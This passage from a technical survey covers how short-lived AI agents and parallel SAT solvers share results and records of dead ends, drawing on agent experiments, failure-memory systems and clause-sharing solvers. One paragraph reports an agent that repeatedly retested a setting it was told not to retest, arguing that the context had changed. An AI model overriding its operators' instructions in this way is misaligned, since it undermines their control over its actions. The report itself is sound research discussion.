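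With a shared store, both agents running gpt-6-astra submitted the right answer in 49 of 50 runs, and in 47 of 50 when a second researcher rebuilt the experiment independently. When each agent had a private store that looked the same as the shared one, there were no runs in either version where both answered correctly. Neither agent could calculate the other's half, so without a shared store it could only get the right answer by guessing.

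Whether agents saved intermediate results depended on the model. In the original version of the main experiment, gpt-6-astra agents that needed each other saved one in every run, compared with 9 of 50 runs for claude-sonnet-5 and none of 100 for gemini-3.7-flash. The other two models could still use stored values. When the researchers put the missing values in the store in advance, both agents gave the right answer in 48 of 50 runs with claude-sonnet-5 and in all 50 with gemini-3.7-flash. Without those values, the agents usually wrote nothing for a partner to find, which is reasonable for an agent that believes it is alone and can remember a two-digit number.

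Removing the phrase "check your workspace again before submitting" from the instructions cut gpt-6-astra's successes from 49 to 1 in the original and from 47 to 0 in the rebuilt version. The agents still checked the workspace at the start, when it was empty, but never looked again after their partner had written something. They also saved their own results less often. Short-lived workers who read the workspace only on arrival would miss everything added during their session, so an organiser should ask them to check it again before they finish and to record partial results even when they have no use for them.

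### Thirty-two people and one map

People may also do less when others are working on the same thing. Mao, Mason and colleagues (2016), in *An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task*, studied this with crisis mapping, in which volunteers turn reports from a disaster area into a map for relief organisations. They assigned people recruited online to 47 teams of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32. Each team had an hour to go through the same 1,567 tweets about a typhoon in the Philippines, pick out reports of damage and place them on a map.

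Their workspace resembled those for agents. Everyone in a team saw the same map, stream of tweets and table of events. They could hide an irrelevant tweet, attach a relevant one to an event, correct or approve other people's entries, open chat rooms and write shared documents. They received no instructions on how to coordinate. A team of 32 contains 496 pairs of people, far too many for members to keep each other informed by private message, but they can all read one table.

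The work was easier to divide than an exploration because the tweets were available from the start. It still needed coordination because several tweets could report the same flooded road, and two people unaware of each other's entries might map it twice.

People in teams put in less effort than people working alone, partly because they chose easier and less productive parts of the job. They also collaborated more as teams grew. In the largest teams, the benefit of collaboration outweighed the loss of effort, and teams of 32 did better than 32 people working independently. There were only four teams of that size, but they performed about as well as the volunteers who had mapped the real typhoon.

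The pay may have contributed to the loss of effort. A team's hourly rate was $6 plus up to $9, depending on how its performance compared with the best team's. If output rises in line with effort, someone working alone could earn up to 90 cents an hour more by working 10% harder. In a team of 32, the same extra effort would add at most three cents an hour to that person's pay.

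## Recording dead ends so that later workers avoid them

A record of failed attempts can save later workers from repeating them. It can also discourage workers from trying a good idea that somebody tried badly, so the content of each entry matters.

### What a failure entry should hold

A useful entry records what the worker tried, what it assumed, how far it got, why it stopped, and what would justify reopening the attempt. In the packing task, the first agent dropped the idea that later won. Its entry might have read: "Placed each shape where it touches the most filled squares. Score barely moved in half an hour. Dropped because my program is too slow to try many placements, not because the packings are bad. Reopen if someone can write a faster one." A reader would then know that the idea is still open and needs a faster program. A shorter entry, such as "Maximising contact: no improvement",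 would not distinguish this idea from a hopeless one.

Two recent systems record different kinds of dead ends. *SearchOS-V1* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that search the web to fill in tables of facts. These workers are short-lived. Each can run at most 20 searches, and the whole job is limited to half an hour. Their shared failure memory covers fruitless queries, websites that won't load and abandoned branches. *AUTOSCIENTISTS* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) describes a team of agents that runs machine learning experiments for hours and keeps a list of the changes that failed.

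| Question | SearchOS entry | AutoScientists entry |
|---|---|---|
| What did the worker try? | A signature that identifies the failed action | The direction tested |
| Under which assumptions? | The task it belongs to | No separate field, though some entries mention other settings |
| How far did it get? | No field | The change in score |
| Why did it fail? | The type of failure | A reason |
| What would reopen it? | No field, but guidance on what to do instead | No field, but a rule for new proposals |
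| How often has it failed? | A count and the latest occurrence | No field |

AutoScientists requires anyone proposing a change in a range that has already failed to state what is different this time. SearchOS strengthens its "do not retry" advice each time the same failure recurs. Strengthening the advice suits failures such as a website that won't load, since it probably won't load for the next agent either. A machine learning setting is more likely to fail only in combination with other settings.

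In one AutoScientists run, agents tried to improve a script that trains a small language model in five minutes. Near the start, an agent cut the model from eight layers to six, and the prediction error rose sharply. The entry for this failure gives the model's width at the time and attributes the rise in error to the loss of about half the model's parameters. After the team had widened the model, an agent cut it from eight layers to seven, which produced the last improvement of the run. An entry that recorded only that fewer layers made the model worse could have prevented that improvement.

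Wang (2026), in *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch*, adds a field that records whether the implementation, the method or the hypothesis failed. Another field records whether the failure applies to this attempt, to a certain range of conditions or in general. The packing idea would have been an implementation failure that applied to one attempt. *Camyla* (2026), which describes a system for research on medical images, explains why such distinctions matter. In a raw log, a syntax error can sit next to the conclusion that a whole line of research is unviable, and the next agent has to work out which is which.

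When an agent fails in Wang's system, a separate agent writes the entry from the code and output left behind. This is meant to avoid relying on the first agent's own account of how close it came to succeeding.

### Why a failed session is weak evidence

A worker who finds nothing in ten minutes may simply have missed the solution. Suppose a branch holds the solution with probability 0.2, and a worker who explores the right branch misses the solution with probability 0.7. If n workers have failed independently, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the solution is there after all:

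0.2 × 0.7ⁿ / (0.2 × 0.7ⁿ + 0.8)

This is 0.15 after one failure, 0.08 after three and under 0.01 after ten. The first failure hardly changes anything.

A failed attempt affects where the next worker should go. Suppose exactly one of five equally promising branches holds the solution, and a worker in that branch has about a 30% chance of finding it. A failure in one branch lowers its probability to 0.15 and raises each of the others to 0.21, so the next worker should try another branch. Once all five have failed once, each is back at 0.2. A team that counted failures would then start a second round, but if it had closed each branch after the first failure, it would have nowhere left to look.

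Noise can also make a good change look like a dead end. In the language model task, prediction error varies between runs of the same script with a standard deviation of about 0.0007. Suppose a change really lowers the error by 0.0005. If the noise is normally distributed and the score to beat is exact, about 24% of first runs would show no improvement, and AutoScientists would reject the change. When a run shows a small improvement, the system repeats it with a different random seed before adopting the change. It doesn't repeat runs that show a small failure, so it guards against false successes better than against false dead ends.

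A failure shows that a path is a dead end only if it comes with a proof, such as a contradiction that one logic solver has derived and every other solver can rely on.

### When all the workers miss the same thing

The formula assumes that the workers' mistakes are independent. Suppose instead that these workers never recognise half of all solutions, and that they miss each solution in the other half with probability 0.4. A single worker still misses 70% of solutions, so the probability after one failure is again 0.15.

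| Failures | Independent mistakes | Shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.007 | 0.11 |

With the blind spot, the probability never falls below 0.11, however many more of these workers try. One failure by a worker who misses only 40% of solutions of either kind would then lower it to about 0.05, which no number of further copies could do. An entry should therefore record which model or person made each attempt. A plain count, like the one in SearchOS, would make ten failures by copies of one model look like much stronger evidence than they are.

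Recording the reason for a dead end doesn't help later workers if the worker who records it has misunderstood the failure. In *LongPuzzleBench* (2026), agents played visual puzzles, reached positions from which they couldn't win, and tried again with various kinds of memory. In all 24 summaries they wrote, the agents blamed a click that hadn't registered or something they hadn't seen. They never mentioned the real cause, that the free holes had run out, and in 15 summaries they told the next attempt to resume the failed one. No retry completed a level, and 79% ended in the same dead end, even though the first moves usually differed. Agents with the full history returned to that dead end at least as often as agents without the history.

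### A team and a single agent with the same list

The AutoScientists experiments are the largest test of a shared list of dead ends, but the agents in them aren't short-lived in the usual sense. The standard team has six agents that run experiments and three that analyse results and make proposals. Each keeps its role and its own memory files throughout a run of several hours. However, each call to an agent is a separate session: the agent reads the files, does one piece of work and stops. The shared files hold the best program so far, the results of every experiment, the agents' discussions and the dead ends.

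Gao and colleagues compared the team with Autoresearch, a program in which one agent proposes and runs all the experiments. Both used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had the same budget for experiments, though the team used more tokens. On average across 24 biomedical tasks, the team ranked at the 74th percentile of human entries and the single agent at the 66th. On a protein task with three runs each, the team's predictions had a correlation of 0.838 with the measurements, compared with 0.809 for the single agent's.

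In the language model task, the team reached an error of about 0.978 after 34 experiments, while the single agent took 65. In a longer run, the single agent reached 0.9773 after 83 experiments, while the team reached 0.9777 after 71, a difference smaller than the noise. From this starting point, the team was faster but did not end up with a better program.

Gao and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time to find out which mattered. Two of these tests concern the list of dead ends. In one, agents could not comment on one another's proposals and results but still had the shared files, including the list. In the other, they had neither the discussion nor the files, so each worked alone.

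| Task | Full team | No discussion, shared files kept | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart toxicity of drugs (higher is better) | 0.867 | 0.819 | 0.853 |
| Communication between cells (higher is better) | 0.924 | 0.908 | 0.435 |
| Binding to blood proteins (higher is better) | 0.873 | 0.714 | 0.784 |
| Language model training (error, lower is better) | 0.9777 | 0.9814 | 0.9833 |

The full team did best on every task. But on two of the four tasks, agents that shared files without discussion did worse than agents that shared nothing, so shared files alone did not reliably help. Each figure comes from a single run, and three repeats of the full team on the heart toxicity task ranged from 0.830 to 0.867, so the differences on that task may be due to chance.

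In the language model task, five of the six isolated agents found the same first improvement within their first two experiments. Gao and colleagues estimate that this duplication used about a third of the budget and suggest that a shared list of dead ends would have prevented it. Access to the best program would have addressed the problem more directly, since the duplicated change was a success.

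In another test, the team and the single agent both started from the program the team had reached after 50 experiments, which had an error of 0.9777. Both received the same list of directions that had already failed. The team recorded seven improvements in 93 experiments and lowered the error to 0.9730, though one of the seven was only a new measurement of the starting program. The single agent found no improvements in 100 experiments, and its best attempt had an error of 0.9783.

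The single agent kept adjusting settings that were already close to their best values. It never proposed the team's first improvement, a change in the order of two operations inside the model. A list of dead ends can help an agent avoid them, but this agent also needed new ideas to try. In the team, the analysts checked which settings nobody had varied, and at least one of every two new proposals had to be bold.

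Both the team and the single agent had the list, so it can't explain the difference between them. Neither ran without it, so the test also doesn't show whether the list helped either one, or helped the team more. None of the ablations removes only the list. An experiment that did could also measure how often agents repeat failures. *Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation* (2026) defines a "repeated-bad rate" for this, which is the share of proposals that make the same kind of change to the same thing as a rejected trial without giving a new reason.

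### What a failure record adds by itself

Wang's experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of the record. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 38 scientific programming tasks and solved 12. A fresh agent with no information about the first attempt also solved 12, while a fresh agent given one record of the failed attempt solved 14. Agents that went through three rounds with the raw code and error output from earlier attempts solved 17, and agents that received one record distilled from three failed rounds solved 18. Comparable conditions differed by only one or two tasks. The distilled record was shorter than the raw feedback, but producing and using it took about 101,000 tokens per task, compared with 56,000 for the three raw rounds.

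In one task, an agent had to predict one person's brain signals from another's. It tried three versions of a neural network, changing the batch size, the training schedule and the number of stages, and every version ran out of time. The distilled record combined these into one failure, caused by too much computation for the processor, and recommended a simple linear regression. The next agent used the regression and passed. If the record had listed three separate failures, that agent might have tried a fourth version of the network.

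Wang also gave agents a bank of records from earlier work on a system of wave equations, then set them three new problems. The agents solved none without the bank, one with only the success records, and all three with only the failure records. But the failure records also contained advice. One named a setting that had already worked for the same kind of initial wave as in one of the new problems, so the agent on that problem was following a recommendation as well as avoiding a mistake.

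*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) compared lessons from successful and failed runs in two simulated environments. Agents did better with lessons from failures than with lessons from successes, and best with both. But when agents received lessons without the evidence behind them, lessons from failures alone caused the most regressions, at just over 9%. An entry should therefore link to the original attempt so that a worker can check the lesson before relying on it.

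A link also keeps the list short. In *LabBook* (2026), an agent that improves programs keeps short notes and looks up exact past attempts when it needs them. It scored 0.994 on a delivery-routing problem, compared with 0.878 with every earlier program and result in its context and 0.667 with only the notes.

Failures are valuable in laboratory science too, but chemists rarely publish them. Moosavi, Chidambaram and colleagues (2019), in *Capturing chemical intuition in synthesis of metal-organic frameworks*, studied porous crystals whose quality depends on the conditions under which they form, such as temperature, solvent and reaction time. Finding good conditions for a new material can take dozens to thousands of experiments, according to the review *Integrating Computational and Experimental Workflows for Accelerated Organic Materials Discovery*. Since the failed attempts were missing from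 the literature, Moosavi and colleagues reconstructed a typical series of them for a material called HKUST-1. They used machine learning on this record to capture the unwritten rules that chemists follow when choosing conditions. The search produced HKUST-1 with the highest surface area reported at the time. This result reflects the whole search, so it doesn't show how much the failures contributed.

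### When the record causes the repetition

Reading about a failure can make a language model more likely to repeat it. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. In a simulated office, a model had to call tools for tasks like looking up a contact or writing a file. Gumaan inserted a slightly wrong call, along with its error message, and measured how likely the model was to repeat the call. Among four possible calls, the probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 before the failure to 0.54 after it.

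To find the cause, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement. Most of the increase remained, so about 83% of it came from the presence of the call's text, which the models tended to copy. The models could sometimes use an error message, but the copying outweighed this benefit. Replacing the call with a description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the effect, and replacing it with only "attempt 1 failed" worked about as well. An instruction not to repeat failed calls made no measurable difference to this probability.

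Gumaan then let one of the models, with half a billion parameters, work through 24 tasks by itself, in at most six steps each.

| What the model sees after a failed call | Failed calls that repeat an earlier one | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| The call and its error message | 31% | 42% |
| The same, with an instruction not to repeat it | 24% | 58% |
| A description of the failure | 16% | 33% |
| The call and its error, with exact repeats blocked by the software | 8% | 42% |
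| Nothing, because the software deletes the failure | 80% | 33% |

The small drop in repeats with the instruction could be chance. The instruction helped the model solve more tasks, but Gumaan couldn't identify why. Describing or blocking the failed call reduced repetition but didn't help the model solve more tasks, since a weak model can avoid one wrong call and still not find the right one.

In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found a related effect in larger models. They gave 11 models hard questions, either alone or with a wrong solution that the model was told to check first. The table shows average accuracy over four mathematics competitions.

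| Model | Question alone | With one wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 83% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 47% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52% | 36% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51% | 18% |

The two strongest models lost little accuracy, and the newest models may lose even less. The open models still lost accuracy on most tests when they were told outright that the solution was wrong. In the Game of 24, their new answers also resembled the wrong one more closely than answers written without it. Accuracy improved when the model first wrote a strategy without seeing the wrong solution, then kept only the steps that were correct and useful. On one competition, this raised GPT-OSS-20B's score from 21% to 46%, still below the 59% it reached when given only the question. The prompts contained complete wrong solutions, so a one-line entry in a list of dead ends might do less harm.

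A capable agent can also ignore a warning by finding a reason why it no longer applies. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes an agent that was instructed not to retest training for 100 epochs (passes through the data) because it causes overfitting. The agent retested it at least six times over several runs, arguing that the context was different. An agent could get around the AutoScientists rule in the same way, because it can nearly always name something that has changed. The rule works better if each entry specifies in advance which changes would justify another test.

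Gumaan's model repeated its mistakes after the software deleted them from the record, whereas new agents in the fresh-start experiments did better without the old record. This happened because Gumaan's model always chose its most probable next words, so deleting a failure put it back in exactly the situation that had led to the mistake. The fresh-start agents began from a better program than their predecessors had, so their situation had changed. When a model's output is partly random, a new attempt can also differ even if nothing else has changed.

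Randomness doesn't fully prevent workers from repeating failures. Suppose a model chooses a certain bad approach 60% of the time. If each new worker starts with no record of the failures, the probability that three in a row choose it is 0.6³, or about 22%. Gumaan concludes that a failure should change the context, but not by adding the failed action itself. For a shared list, this means describing the failure in other words, keeping the original code or text in a separate file, and having the software that runs the experiments reject exact repeats.

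## Sharing learned conflict clauses among SAT and constraint solvers

Logic solvers also share exact records of dead ends. When a solver reaches a dead end, it identifies which of its choices caused it and turns them into a rule that any other solver can use. Thousands of solvers can exchange such rules every second.

SAT solvers work on the satisfiability problem, which consists of variables that can each be true or false and a list of conditions called clauses. A clause is a set of alternatives, such as "not a, or b", of which at least one must hold. The solver must either find values that satisfy every clause or prove that none exist. To check a chip design, for example, an engineer can describe a fault as a list of clauses. If no values satisfy them all, the fault can't occur. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ possible assignments, so no solver can try them one by one.

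### How a solver learns from a conflict

Most modern solvers use conflict-driven clause learning. The solver guesses a value for one variable, works out which other values the clauses now force, and guesses again. Suppose the problem includes these two clauses:

- not a, or not b, or c
- not b, or not c

The solver first sets a to true, which forces nothing yet. It then sets x to true, although x appears in neither clause, and then sets b to true. Now the first clause can hold only if c is true, and the second only if c is false, so the solver has reached a conflict.

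To find the cause, the solver combines the two clauses in a step called resolution. If c is false, the first clause requires "not a, or not b". If c is true, the second requires "not b". Either way, "not a, or not b" must hold, so the solver adds it as a new clause.

The new clause rules out every assignment in which a and b are both true, which is a quarter of all assignments. The two original clauses already ruled these out between them, but a solver would detect this only after setting a and b and working out what follows for c. Because the new clause follows from the original clauses alone, it is valid for every worker on the same problem, including one that has set x to false.

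The solver also uses the learned clause to decide how far to go back. It returns to the earliest point at which the clause forces a value. Here, that is right after the first guess, because once a is true, b must be false. The solver undoes both b and x, keeps a, and sets b to false before it guesses anything else. If it had made a hundred unrelated guesses between a and b, it would undo all of them too. Ordinary backtracking would undo only the last guess and set b to false. If everything under x = true then failed, the solver would set x to false, try b = true again and run into the same conflict.

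The note "L is not 8 if R is 9" from the DONALD + GERALD puzzle can also be written as the clause "R is not 9, or L is not 8".

### From circuits to constraint solvers

The idea is older than modern SAT solvers. In 1977, Stallman and Sussman described a program that analysed electronic circuits by guessing the operating state of each transistor and calculating what followed. It recorded which guesses each conclusion depended on. When two conclusions contradicted each other, it could go back to a guess that had contributed to the contradiction, even if that wasn't the latest guess. Stallman and Sussman called this dependency-directed backtracking. The program also stored the conflicting combination of guesses as a "nogood" and never tried it again. In 1996, Marques-Silva and Sakallah built a SAT solver called GRASP that turned each conflict into a clause in the way described above.

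Constraint solvers handle richer problems, such as timetables, in which a variable can take many values and a single rule can cover many variables. Writing out every rule as clauses in advance could produce far too many clauses. Lazy clause generation writes a clause only when a rule excludes a value. In the puzzle, once R is 9, the rule for the second column excludes L = 8, and the solver writes "R is not 9, or L is not 8" as the explanation. It can then analyse conflicts as a SAT solver does. Google's OR-Tools CP-SAT, which works this way, won gold in the fixed, free and parallel categories of the 2026 constraint-solving competition run by MiniZinc (2026).

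### Why solvers can't share everything

*An Empirical Study on Learned Clause Overlaps In Distributed SAT Solving* (Borowitz, Schreiber and Sanders, 2024) reports that a solver learns about 10,000 clauses a second. At that rate, 768 solvers produce nearly eight million a second. If they shared every clause, each solver would receive 767 for every one it learned itself. Solvers regularly delete some of their own clauses because each one takes up memory and slows down finding forced values.

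Solvers can reduce the memory that shared clauses take up more easily than the time spent processing them. *Scalable Proof-Producing Multi-Threaded SAT Solving with Gimsatul* (Fleury and Biere, 2022) describes a solver whose threads (parallel strands of one program) all read the same stored copy of a clause. This works within a single machine, but each thread still spends time on every clause it uses.

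Solvers therefore share only some of their learned clauses, and the simplest criterion for choosing them is length. A clause with two alternatives rules out a quarter of all assignments, while one with ten rules out less than a thousandth. Short clauses also force values sooner, because a clause forces its last alternative to be true only when all the others are false.

Another criterion is the literal block distance (LBD), which counts how many separate guesses produced the values of a clause's variables. In the example, a and b came from two different guesses, so "not a, or not b" has an LBD of 2. If setting a to true had also forced d and e to be true, the clause "not a, or not d, or not e, or not b" would have four alternatives but still an LBD of 2. When a solver works alone, LBD is a good guide to which clauses to keep.

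A learned clause is valid for every solver, but its literal block distance (LBD), one solver's estimate of how useful the clause is, may not carry over to other solvers because they have made different guesses. Schreiber, Rigi-Luperti and Biere tested this in *Streamlining Distributed SAT Solver Design*, using 768 processor cores on 396 problems. They randomly shuffled the LBD values among shared clauses of the same length. The solvers finished 290 problems with the shuffled values and 289 with the real ones.

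### Filters and fixed budgets

In *HordeSat* (Balyo, Sanders and Sinz, 2015), each process ran a few solvers and sent out a fixed-size message of clauses about once a second. The message held 1,500 numbers, each standing for one alternative in a clause. The process added the shortest clauses first and dropped any that didn't fit. If there was room left over, it had one of its solvers supply more clauses.

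HordeSat removed duplicates with a Bloom filter, a compact record of which clauses a process has already seen. The filter saves space by allowing occasional false matches, so a few new clauses are discarded as duplicates. Balyo and colleagues also cleared the filters periodically, because early tests showed that letting clauses be shared again later worked better than banning repeats altogether. Borowitz and colleagues found that when solvers learned the same clause more than once, 80% of the repeats came within 16 seconds of the first, which probably explains why a filter only needs to remember recent clauses.

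Even when each process sends a message of fixed size, the amount each solver must read grows with the number of processes. With 512 processes, HordeSat's messages total 768,000 numbers a round. Schreiber and Sanders (2022), in *Scalable SAT Solving in the Cloud*, solved this in a successor called Mallob by arranging the processes in a tree. Each process merges its own clauses with those from the two processes below it, removes duplicates, keeps the shortest clauses up to a limit, and passes the result upwards. The process at the top sends the final selection back to everyone.

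For u combined messages of size β, the limit is u × α^(log₂ u) × β, where the organiser chooses α between ½ and 1. Each doubling of the group multiplies the limit by 2α, so the limit stays at β if α is ½. With α = 0.75, 512 processes can share up to about 58,000 numbers a round. Mallob with 640 cores outperformed an updated HordeSat with 2,560, though Mallob had other improvements too.

Mallob also lets solvers join or leave during a run. A solver that joins late has missed the clauses shared earlier, so each filter deletes a random half of its entries at regular intervals. The solvers can then share important clauses again, and late joiners catch up without reading the full history.

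### Racing solvers or splitting the formula

HordeSat and Mallob began as portfolio solvers, which run many solvers on the same whole problem until one finishes. A solver's speed depends heavily on settings such as how it picks the next variable to guess, and no setting is best for every problem. ManySAT was the first parallel portfolio for SAT. Plingeling, which won the parallel track of the 2014 SAT Competition, runs differently configured copies of one solver on a single computer. HordeSat extended the approach to clusters and can use almost any existing solver. It also gives solvers different values to try first for the variables, so they start in different parts of the search.

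Cube-and-conquer divides the search instead. It picks a few variables and turns each combination of their values into a separate subproblem, called a cube. Splitting on two Boolean variables, for example, gives four cubes. The original problem has a solution exactly when at least one cube does. A "look-ahead" solver chooses the splits and can produce millions of cubes, which clause-learning solvers then work through.

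Splitting a problem badly can take longer than not splitting it. Suppose a solver needs either one hour or ten hours to prove that a problem has no solution, with equal probability, for an average of 5.5 hours. Four independent solvers racing on the whole problem finish when the fastest one does, after 1.6 hours on average. If they instead split the problem into four parts that are each as hard as the original, all four must finish, which takes 9.4 hours on average. Balyo and colleagues cite a proof that, unless the splits are ideal, there is some distribution of run times for which splitting is slower than racing.

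Cube-and-conquer can be extremely effective when someone knows how to split the problem well. In *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) used it on a question that had been open for decades, whether the positive whole numbers can be divided into two groups so that neither contains three numbers with a² + b² = c². Each number gets a variable that is true if the number belongs to the first group. The triple 3, 4, 5 then gives two clauses, one requiring at least one of the three to be in the first group and the other requiring at least one to be outside it.

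The answer is no, because a division exists for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825. The computation took about two days on 800 cores and relied heavily on splitting rules designed for this problem. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a later reconstruction with a million cubes, which took 508 days of processor time, or about 44 seconds per cube. A very hard search can therefore be divided into sessions that average less than a minute, once somebody has found a good way to split it.

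### What sharing adds

Solvers in a portfolio last longer, usually for the whole run. In the experiments by Schreiber and colleagues, a run lasted at most five minutes per problem. The table compares their new version of MallobSat, the SAT solver within Mallob, with a single sequential solver on 400 problems. The typical speed-up is a geometric mean, so a few extreme results affect it less than they would an ordinary average. The other speed-up compares the total time on all the problems both could solve, so long runs count for more.

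| Cores | Problems solved | Typical speed-up | Speed-up in total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 294 | 8.4 | 20.0 |
| 192 | 311 | 14.7 | 40.2 |
| 768 | 327 | 21.7 | 82.7 |
| 3,072 | 334 | 26.7 | 111.5 |

Using 64 times as many cores roughly tripled the typical speed-up, but many of the problems are too easy to keep thousands of cores busy. On problems that took the sequential solver at least an hour, 3,072 cores gave a speed-up of 315.

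Older speed-up figures can look much better. HordeSat's average speed-up on 2,048 cores was 407, but its median was 13. Schreiber and Sanders (2024) argue in *MallobSat* that an ordinary average of speed-ups has no statistical meaning. A single problem that one of the parallel solvers happened to solve quickly can dominate the average.

All the solvers in the table shared clauses. To measure the effect of sharing, Schreiber and Sanders ran 768 cores with and without it, and with and without deliberate differences between the solvers. The differences helped a great deal when the solvers didn't share, but with sharing, the group remained competitive even with only about 40 distinct solver programs. At 3,072 cores, copies of one standard solver that differed only in their random numbers and first values were competitive if they shared clauses, while a full mix of solvers that didn't share was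 not.

The later version solved 322 of 396 problems using identical copies that shared clauses. Giving the copies different random numbers and first values raised this only to 324. Identical copies start to search differently because they receive clauses at slightly different moments, and a small early difference changes every later guess. Language model agents that share promising ideas can all end up working on the same one. Sharing clauses is less likely to make solvers converge, because a clause only rules something out.

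Sharing learned clauses helps most when a problem has no solution. Balyo and colleagues tested 16 processes on randomly generated problems and found that sharing was essential for those without a solution but slightly harmful for those with one. Solvers must rule out every assignment to prove that no solution exists, so every exclusion is progress, whereas a single solver can find a solution by guessing well. On problems from practical applications, sharing helped whether or not a solution existed.

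Sharing learned clauses doesn't eliminate duplicated effort. Borowitz and colleagues found that a median of 5% of learned clauses were repeats with 48 solvers, 19% with 192 and 34% with 768. On some kinds of problem, nearly every clause was a repeat. Most repeats appeared in the first few seconds, possibly because every solver began by simplifying the problem in the same way.

### The SAT Competitions of 2025 and 2026

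The annual SAT Competition compares solvers on a new set of problems. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that MallobSat won the parallel track by solving 337 problems within 1,000 seconds each. The runner-up, PL-PRS-Kissat, solved 334. The best sequential solver solved 327 within 5,000 seconds each. The competition had no track for large clusters that year.

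That track returned in 2026. The table shows the winners' results as reported in *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a news post by SAtRes, the research group behind Mallob. The last column is the number of cores multiplied by the time limit.

| Track | Time limit | Problems solved | Maximum core-seconds per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 5,000 s | 276 | 5,000 |
| 32 cores | 1,000 s | 300 | 32,000 |
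| 800 cores | 200 s | 301 | 160,000 |

Mallob won both parallel tracks, although it was the only qualified entrant on 800 cores. On that larger machine, it had up to five times as much computation per problem as on the smaller one and solved only one more problem, but it needed at most a fifth of the time. Clause sharing can't explain all of Mallob's lead over the sequential winner, since Mallob also had far more computing power.

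*Mallob with Cascading Preprocessing in the SAT Competition 2026* (Schreiber, Rigi-Luperti et al., 2026) describes a system that is no longer much of a portfolio. It runs an array of nearly identical solvers that only search, along with a few that use a different method. Separate programs simplify the problem during the search. As they finish, Mallob gradually moves its solvers from the original problem to the simplified one.

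### Checking a proof that many solvers wrote

Anyone can check a solution by inserting the values into the clauses. Checking that there is no solution is harder, and one wrong clause from a faulty solver could make the whole group miss the only solution. Solvers therefore write a proof, which lists the clauses they learned in order and ends with the empty clause, which has no alternatives and so cannot be satisfied.

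To check one step, a program assumes that every alternative in the new clause is false and looks for a contradiction. For "not a, or not b", it sets a and b to true. The first original clause then forces c to be true, which violates the second. In newer proof formats, each step also lists the earlier clauses it relies on, so the checker doesn't have to search for them.

When solvers share clauses, no single solver's list of derived clauses is a complete proof of unsatisfiability. *Producing Proofs of Unsatisfiability with Distributed Clause-Sharing SAT Solvers* (Michaelson, Schreiber and colleagues, 2025) solves this by giving each derived clause a number that identifies the solver that derived it. With eight original clauses and two solvers, one solver numbers its clauses 9, 11, 13 and so on, and the other uses 10, 12, 14 and so on. A clause keeps its number when another solver imports it.

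Suppose the second solver derives the empty clause as clause 14. A program can merge the two lists, adding each clause only after those it relies on. The program works backwards from clause 14 and discards any clause that didn't contribute to it, such as clause 13. With over 1,500 solver threads, assembling and checking a proof took about three times as long as solving the problem. But the merged proof can exceed hundreds of gigabytes, and a single checker has to read all of it in order.

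Another method checks every step while the search is running. Each solver has its own checker, which attaches a fingerprint to every clause it has verified. Only the checkers can compute these fingerprints, so a checker that receives a clause from another solver can accept it without repeating the work. This is fast but leaves no proof to examine later. One variant of the 2026 Mallob entry worked this way. SAtRes reports that this variant performed much worse than the main version, though it also used a different underlying solver.

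Götz, Dörr and Schreiber (2026), in *A Natively Parallel Proof Framework for Clause-Sharing SAT Solving*, keep the separate lists and check them in parallel. Each checker goes through one solver's list and provisionally accepts every imported clause. It then sends these clauses to the checkers for the solvers that produced them, and those checkers confirm that the clauses appear in their solvers' lists. To prevent circular arguments, in which solvers justify their clauses by each other's, every clause may rely only on clauses with lower numbers. In tests on up to 3,072 cores, the method checked proofs much faster than the earlier methods that produce a lasting proof.

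Proofs from cube-and-conquer are easier to combine. The checker has to confirm that no cube has a solution and that the cubes together cover every possibility. For the reconstructed Pythagorean triples proof, a formally verified checker confirmed the coverage in 12 minutes. Checking the million cubes took 2,608 days of processor time, about five times as long as solving them. Each step takes little computation to check, but the steps filled 389 terabytes.

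### Why prose notes don't work like clauses

Clauses are exact, so a program can immediately check whether a proposed assignment violates one. But a solver that simplifies the problem by eliminating a variable can no longer import clauses that mention that variable. With 768 cores, Schreiber and colleagues found that solvers could typically import 62% of the clauses they received, and about a fifth of them could import less than half. Turning off all such simplification let the solvers solve 12 more problems, partly because it left more time for searching. When one core then simplified the problem for all the solvers, they solved another 19. A prose note such as "Maximising contact doesn't work" is far less exact than a clause. It could refer to many different packing programs, and each reader has to judge whether a new proposal is one of them.

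A clause also remains valid outside the branch where a solver found it, because it includes every condition it depends on. The solver finds these conditions by tracing each forced value back to its cause. Someone writing a note can list only the conditions they have noticed. The agents in *LongPuzzleBench* never mentioned the condition that had stopped them.

Checking a clause takes a few mechanical steps and doesn't require trusting its source, while checking a note that an approach fails may require repeating the whole attempt. Replacing a lost clause takes only some extra time, because a solver can learn it again, so HordeSat could drop clauses whenever a message was full. Dropping a prose note could lose an hour's work, since the note may be the only record of it.

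Some findings in an informal search do have all these properties. For instance, a counterexample to a proposed lemma is exact, holds for everyone and is often quick to check. Most dead ends, however, are failures to find something, and they rarely come with a short proof that it doesn't exist.

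## Evolving programs from a shared database

Short-lived workers can avoid the vagueness of prose notes by passing on programs instead. A verifier can run a program and score the result without anyone knowing why the worker wrote it that way. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, runs its whole search this way. Each worker is a single call to a language model, which writes one short function and stops. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) reports using on the order of a million such calls to reach its results.

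### The FunSearch loop

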